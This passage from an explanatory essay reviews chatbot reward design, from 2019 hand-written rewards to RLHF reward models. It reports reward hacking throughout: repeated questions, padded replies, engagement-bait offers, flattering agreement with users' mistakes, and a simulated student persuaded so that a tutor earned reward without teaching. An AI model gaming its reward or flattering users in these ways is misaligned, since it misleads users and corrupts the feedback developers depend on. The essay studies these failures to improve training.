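Waiting for users to return doesn't remove the problem either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after one in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. The study doesn't show that these messages caused people to stay, but a reward for length would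 favour them either way.

### What a controlled experiment had found

Two of the five rewards, low repetition and similarity, follow measures that See and colleagues had tested earlier in 2019, in an experiment that also covered questions. They built 28 versions of a chatbot, each with a different setting for these behaviors, and more than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each one. The scores below measure how much people enjoyed the chat on a scale from 1 to 4, corrected for strict and lenient raters. Each has a standard deviation of about 0.1.

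| Version | Replies with a question | Two-word sequences repeated from earlier replies | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 28.8% | 4.7% | 3.04 |
| No control | 80.9% | 46.9% | 2.29 |
| Repetition control only | 50.0% | 0.7% | 2.82 |
| Repetition control, almost no questions | 2.0% | 0.1% | 2.84 |
| Repetition control, many questions | 65.7% | 0.8% | 2.99 |
| Repetition control, more questions | 79.7% | 1.3% | 2.87 |
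| Repetition control, a question almost every time | 99.5% | 7.6% | 2.74 |

Repetition affected ratings far more than questions did. Two versions asked questions in about 80% of their replies, and the one that repeated itself scored 0.58 lower. Going from almost no questions to the highest-rated share raised the score by only 0.15, barely more than the uncertainty. The chatbot trained with REINFORCE on the question reward alone asked questions very often and repeated itself constantly, so its low rating would be expected from these figures.

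Reducing repetition a lot seems safe, since chatbots with the best settings repeated themselves less than people do and raters didn't object. As a chatbot asks more questions, its score rises slowly and then falls, so a reward that always increases with more questions eventually encourages too many of them.

The evidence for similarity was already discouraging. See and colleagues raised the scores of words close in meaning to the partner's last message, which increased the average cosine between message and reply:

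| Average cosine between message and reply | Enjoyment |
|---|---|
| −0.09 | 2.45 |
| 0.14 | 2.97 |
| 0.44 | 2.83 |
| 0.67 | 2.42 |
| 0.73 | 2.06 |

The best version had a cosine close to 0.17, the figure for human replies in the same collection of conversations. At the highest settings, the chatbot could produce lists of related words that made no sense. After reading 100 examples, the researchers judged a moderate increase to be an improvement, but people who later chatted with that version rated it a slightly worse listener. Saleh and colleagues used a better way of turning sentences into vectors, but their reward was still highest for a reply that means the same as the message.

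### A good measure can be a bad reward

Similarity had looked promising in conversations with chatbots that had not been trained for it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who worked on the same platform for live chats, compared the 100 best-rated conversations with the 100 worst. In the best ones, the chatbots' replies were closer in meaning to the users' messages. Users also tended to leave when replies were unrelated.

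An invented chatbot shows how a measure can track quality closely in such conversations and fail as a reward:

| Kind of reply | Share of replies | Similarity to the message | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant answer | 50% | 0.60 | 5 |
| Unrelated remark | 49% | 0.10 | 2 |
| Echo of the message | 1% | 0.95 | 1 |

Similarity and rating have a correlation of 0.92 across these replies because echoes are too rare to affect it. A policy that maximizes similarity will produce only echoes, and its average rating will fall from 3.49 to 1. Training changed the mixture of replies for which the correlation was accurate.

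A high correlation supports using a measure to compare chatbots that have not trained on it, but only ratings collected after training can support using it as a reward. See and colleagues provide intermediate evidence, because they deliberately changed each habit and asked new people what they thought. Their settings covered extremes that a collection of ordinary conversations would not. But a reinforcement learner can also find behaviour that no setting produced, such as asking the same question in every turn.

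### All five rewards together

Saleh and colleagues argued that a mix of rewards with partly conflicting aims is hard to exploit. In their second test, they compared chatbots trained on all five rewards with two trained without reinforcement learning, VHRED and a Transformer (a newer kind of network) of comparable capacity. They also tested Batch Ψ, their name for the method Jaques and colleagues had used to learn from recorded chats.

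| Chatbot | Total | Quality | Relatedness | Diversity | Fluency | Chat length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHRL | 14.49 | 2.91 | 2.67 | 4.26 | 4.65 | 12.84 |
| VHRED (no reinforcement learning) | 14.27 | 2.84 | 2.47 | 4.43 | 4.53 | 10.94 |
| REINFORCE | 13.84 | 2.89 | 2.80 | 3.67 | 4.47 | 11.60 |
| Transformer | 12.36 | 2.62 | 2.34 | 3.23 | 4.17 | 11.28 |
| VHRL with separate updates | 12.24 | 2.46 | 2.02 | 3.61 | 4.15 | 12.14 |
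| Batch Ψ | 11.17 | 2.17 | 1.98 | 3.13 | 3.89 | 11.44 |

Reinforcement learning on words (REINFORCE) lowered the total human rating from 14.27 to 13.84, while VHRL raised it to 14.49. The whole loss under REINFORCE came from diversity, which fell by 0.76. Its quality rating rose slightly, although Saleh and colleagues describe the result as a slight loss of overall quality. Raters also found REINFORCE's replies more closely related to what they had said.

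The paper reports no confidence intervals or significance tests for any of these ratings. The earlier test by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, which included a VHRED network trained on the same Reddit conversations, gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Based on the spread of its ratings, the difference in quality between two chatbots would have a standard error of about 0.2 even with 100 raters for each, while the measured difference between VHRL and VHRED was 0.07. That earlier VHRED network's ratings on the same four scales total 14.42, almost as high as VHRL's total. The gain from VHRL is therefore too small to count as an improvement. REINFORCE's loss of diversity is more likely to be real, because it is about twice its standard error even with only 50 raters per chatbot.

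No chatbot in this test reached 3 out of 7 for quality. In the test of single rewards, VHRL scored 3.00 with the low-repetition reward and 3.27 with the question reward, both well below the midpoint of 4.

VHRL trained the chatbot to be more cheerful and less toxic, and people still liked it about as much as before. Neither REINFORCE nor the chatbots of Jaques and colleagues had managed this. Saleh and colleagues also point to VHRL's longer chats as a sign that users were more interested, but those chats were shorter than the ones with the chatbot that repeated its question.

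The ratings give the claim about mixed rewards only limited support. REINFORCE scored 2.45 for diversity with the question reward alone and 3.67 with all five rewards, so the mixture did prevent the worst collapse. But half the mixture's weight was on a penalty for repetition, which opposes the exploit that REINFORCE had learned. The result shows that a penalty aimed at a known exploit works, but it is little evidence about exploits that nobody has thought of. The seven-part reward of Jaques and colleagues was also a mixture, but their simplest chatbot still asked a question every turn.

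VHRL may have done worse with the mixture than with a single reward. Its quality rating was 3.27 with the question reward alone and 2.91 with all five rewards, although the ratings come from different tests. Saleh and colleagues tried only one set of weights. They also didn't train a chatbot on the mixture without the repetition penalty, which would have shown whether conflicting aims protect a reward or whether the penalty alone does.

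## Did rewards learned from people end the exploitation?

Li and colleagues would have preferred rewards from people to their own formulas. Developers of large language models now use a close substitute, a network trained to predict which replies people prefer. Models trained on such rewards no longer produce the broken questions of the 2019 chatbots, but they still pad their replies, end with offers nobody asked for and agree with users who are wrong.

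### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A network called the reward model reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number r. Training adjusts the network until differences between its numbers predict the choices, most often through the Bradley–Terry formula

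P(people prefer reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the two scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%, and two points make it 88%. After training, the reward model can score any new reply without a person, so it replaces both the formulas of 2016 and the weights for adding them up. Much of the remaining recipe is familiar, with a model that first learns by imitation, reinforcement learning on its own replies, and usually a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. (In 2017 some researchers had tried rewarding replies that a second network, trained to tell human replies from generated ones, took for human.)

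### Longer replies and closing offers

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies writing style, especially length, as what models exploit most often. It reports the same exploitation under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) measured how much of this comes from reinforcement learning by comparing the same model before and after it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to imitate about 6,000 replies, then applied reinforcement learning on 7,560 prompts, using a reward model learned from human preferences. One version answered directly and another wrote out its reasoning first. The table shows how each version's replies changed during reinforcement learning, averaged over the prompts of two chat benchmarks.

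| Feature of the replies | Direct answers | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | +166 | +170 |
| Number of bullet points | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Share ending in "engagement bait", such as an offer to say more | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Share praising themselves, such as "Here is a comprehensive response" | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

The closing offers resemble the 2016 chatbot's habit of ending on a question, though this time no formula rewarded them. They likely appear because raters who compare single replies see the offer but never have to deal with it in the next turn.

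Quality also rose, at least according to other language models. The version that answered directly went from −10.6 to 33.2 on WildBench, which compares replies with GPT-4's on a scale from −100 to 100, and from 26.8 to 46.7 on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects scores for length. This is a better outcome than in 2020, when the chatbots of Jaques and colleagues earned more reward than their starting model but got worse ratings. The extra words and offers came with a real improvement, so they are harder to notice and do less harm.

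Bhaskar and colleagues also deliberately made the reward exploitable by adding half a standard deviation to it for any reply that contained the word "absolutely". Even with a capable starting model, the share of direct replies containing the word rose from 3% before training to 95% after 100 steps. The reasoning version reached 96% by step 70.

Learned rewards do not always favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on maths problems in which the correct solution was sometimes the concise one and sometimes the verbose one. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them picked it 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. Three of these four belong to the same Skywork family as the reward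 model that made replies 166 words longer in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment. The results don't conflict, because maths solutions and chat are different material, but the maths figures alone would have suggested that replies would get shorter.

### A written correction and its side effect

The obvious remedy for padding is to add a hand-written rule to the learned reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on

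reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four training runs for each setting. The penalty shortened the replies. It also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. With λ at 0, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before reinforcement learning. The written rule therefore caused the damage, and training on the learned reward alone had not.

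Lamparth and colleagues argue that a penalty on one feature pushes the model towards other features that also earn reward. An invented example with λ at 4 shows how:

| Reply | Reward model's score | Tokens | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct, with reasons | 10 | 400 | −6 |
| Short, correct, hedged | 5 | 100 | 1 |
| Short, certain, wrong | 6 | 50 | 4 |

The reward model scored certainty higher than accuracy from the start, but this flaw did no harm as long as the long reply scored higher than both short ones.

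Developers usually check such a correction on a fixed collection of replies. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a collection can separate a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every reply, because the trained model writes different replies from those in the collection. Similarity had the same problem as a reward in 2019. It tracked good conversations well until a chatbot was trained on it. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases and found that none came with the evidence needed to show that the bias was gone. They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward from at least two starting models and reporting how length, confidence and flattery change.

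### Flattery

The 2016 reward formulas did not include human opinions, so a chatbot could not raise its reward through flattery. Agreeing with people can raise the reward when it depends on what they like to hear, and the KL-control chatbots that learned from users' reactions in 2019 had already become more polite and supportive. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Shapira and colleagues cite an OpenAI account attributing such regressions to giving short-term preference signals too much weight.

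Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement with a mistake. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

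They then tested whether this gap predicts behaviour, using best-of-N selection, in which a program draws N replies from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Increasing N, which optimizes more strongly for the reward, raised the share of flattering answers on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and lowered it on the others. For example, if a model agreed with a mistake in 30% of its replies and the reward model always scored agreement higher, best-of-4 would return an agreeing reply 76% of the time, because only one of the four replies would need to agree. If the reward model always scored correction higher, the figure would be below 1%.

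Whether the learned reward favours agreement or correction depends on the raters' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply, over pairs in which one reply agrees and the other corrects. If raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine such pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is −0.09. The learned reward then favours correction, even though raters favoured agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

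Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, which is a penalty on agreeing replies. In the simplest case, with one agreeing and one correcting reply, the penalty equals the gap between their scores. They did not train a model with this penalty, and they warn that any practical detector of agreement will make errors that a model can learn to exploit.

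### Loops between simulated speakers

Conversations between language models can still become repetitive. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) had two models respond to each other from a variety of opening sentences, with at most 50 tokens per turn. After some steps, the models in many conversations kept returning similar text to each other. The paper suggests training with a penalty for repetition or a measure of novelty, and the information-flow reward (r2) was a reward of this kind.

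In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate copies of themselves on 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They turned each reply into a vector and compared where the debates ended. Debates on the same topic began alike, but each model drifted into its own region of the vector space, even when the speakers had no side to defend. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's report that when copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk to each other, over 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols.

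Two chatbots thanking each other looks like flattery between models that both learned to please. The evidence for that explanation is thin, because Ko and Geiping compared different finished models, not the same model before and after reinforcement learning. In 2016, the mutual information model also looped without reinforcement learning.

### Writing rewards for whole conversations again

RLHF mostly scores single replies, so it has the short-sightedness that Li and colleagues set out to cure. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, two of whom had also worked on the 2016 paper, returned to a written reward for the whole conversation:

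reward = task success + interactivity − min(λ × tokens, 1).

The measure of task success depends on the task, such as whether a maths answer is correct. A language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1, and the last term penalizes text that the user has to read and write. To score a reply, the program continues the conversation for a few turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing a user with a hidden goal, and averages the reward over these continuations.

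The design avoids several faults of the 2016 work. The interactivity score and the length penalty cannot exceed 1, so neither can dominate the total as r2 could. Long conversations reduce the reward, whereas the 2016 tests counted length as a success. The tests also use a different model as the simulated user than training did. But much of the protection against exploitation comes from the task, since a maths problem has a right answer, unlike chit-chat.

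Wu and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared the trained version with the same model under instructions to ask clarifying questions:

| Task (measure of success) | Success: untrained | Success: instructed | Success: trained | Interactivity: untrained | Interactivity: instructed | Interactivity: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a document (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
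| Coding (tests passed, %) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths (correct, %) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

In document writing, the instruction alone accounts for 2.8 of the 4.6 points gained on BLEU. Interactivity rose far more than task success, but it is the least trustworthy measure because the reward includes a language model's score for interactivity. A study with 201 crowdworkers writing documents is stronger evidence. The trained model raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%, which makes it unlikely that the model was asking needless questions.

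Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained the simulated user instead of the chatbot. They did this because, in earlier work on tutoring, a simulated student was easily talked into a learning style that was easier to teach, so the teacher could earn its reward without teaching better. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model provides the reward, scoring each line 1 if it fits the persona in the prompt and 0 if it does not.

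Consistency rose by 58.5% in open-ended chat, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients. The untrained model had scored 0.62 out of 1 in chat, so that increase would bring it close to the maximum. The test used the same measure as the reward, and the human check covered only ten dialogues per model. Abdulhai and colleagues concede that the reward may penalize justified changes of mind. For example, it would give the highest score to a simulated patient who never improves, whatever the therapist says.

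### Reward, starting model or penalty?

Current models differ from the 2016 chatbot in more than their reward. Bhaskar and colleagues applied the same reward model and training procedure to different starting points. Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.2 on WildBench when it had first learned to imitate good replies, and −4.8 when reinforcement learning began directly from the raw model. Much of the fluency that separates today's exploits from Batch Q's therefore comes from the starting model. The padding and closing offers come from training on the reward, since they increased between two versions of one model.

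The KL penalty's contribution is harder to isolate. Bhaskar and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001 and Lamparth and colleagues 0.02, but the weights are not comparable across rewards. The best-of-N results suggest that a stronger penalty would reduce flattery on some prompts but also lead to fewer corrections on others.

### The case for written rewards today

A hand-written reward doesn't require collecting human comparisons, which is why Wu and colleagues and Abdulhai and colleagues could train on large numbers of simulated conversations. Its faults are also easier to find. Anyone who reads the 2019 question rule can see that "What?" earns the full reward, whereas people would discover a bonus for "absolutely" in a learned reward model with billions of parameters only through its effects. A developer can also fix a formula by changing one line, as Saleh and colleagues did when they put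 half the weight on avoiding repetition.

Some requirements also suit a rule better than a learned score. For example, a program can check exactly whether a reply contains commas. Bhaskar and colleagues found that their models did poorly on a benchmark of simple instructions such as "do not use commas". They attribute this to the reward model, because a network trained on preferences has trouble telling whether a reply obeyed.

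The length penalty took little compute and was easy to read and adjust, but it still made a model less accurate. The newer written rewards are also less transparent than the old ones, because a language model applies them. The criterion "fits the persona" is plain English, but in chit-chat, the verdicts of the language model that Abdulhai and colleagues used as a judge matched people's only 74.6% of the time.
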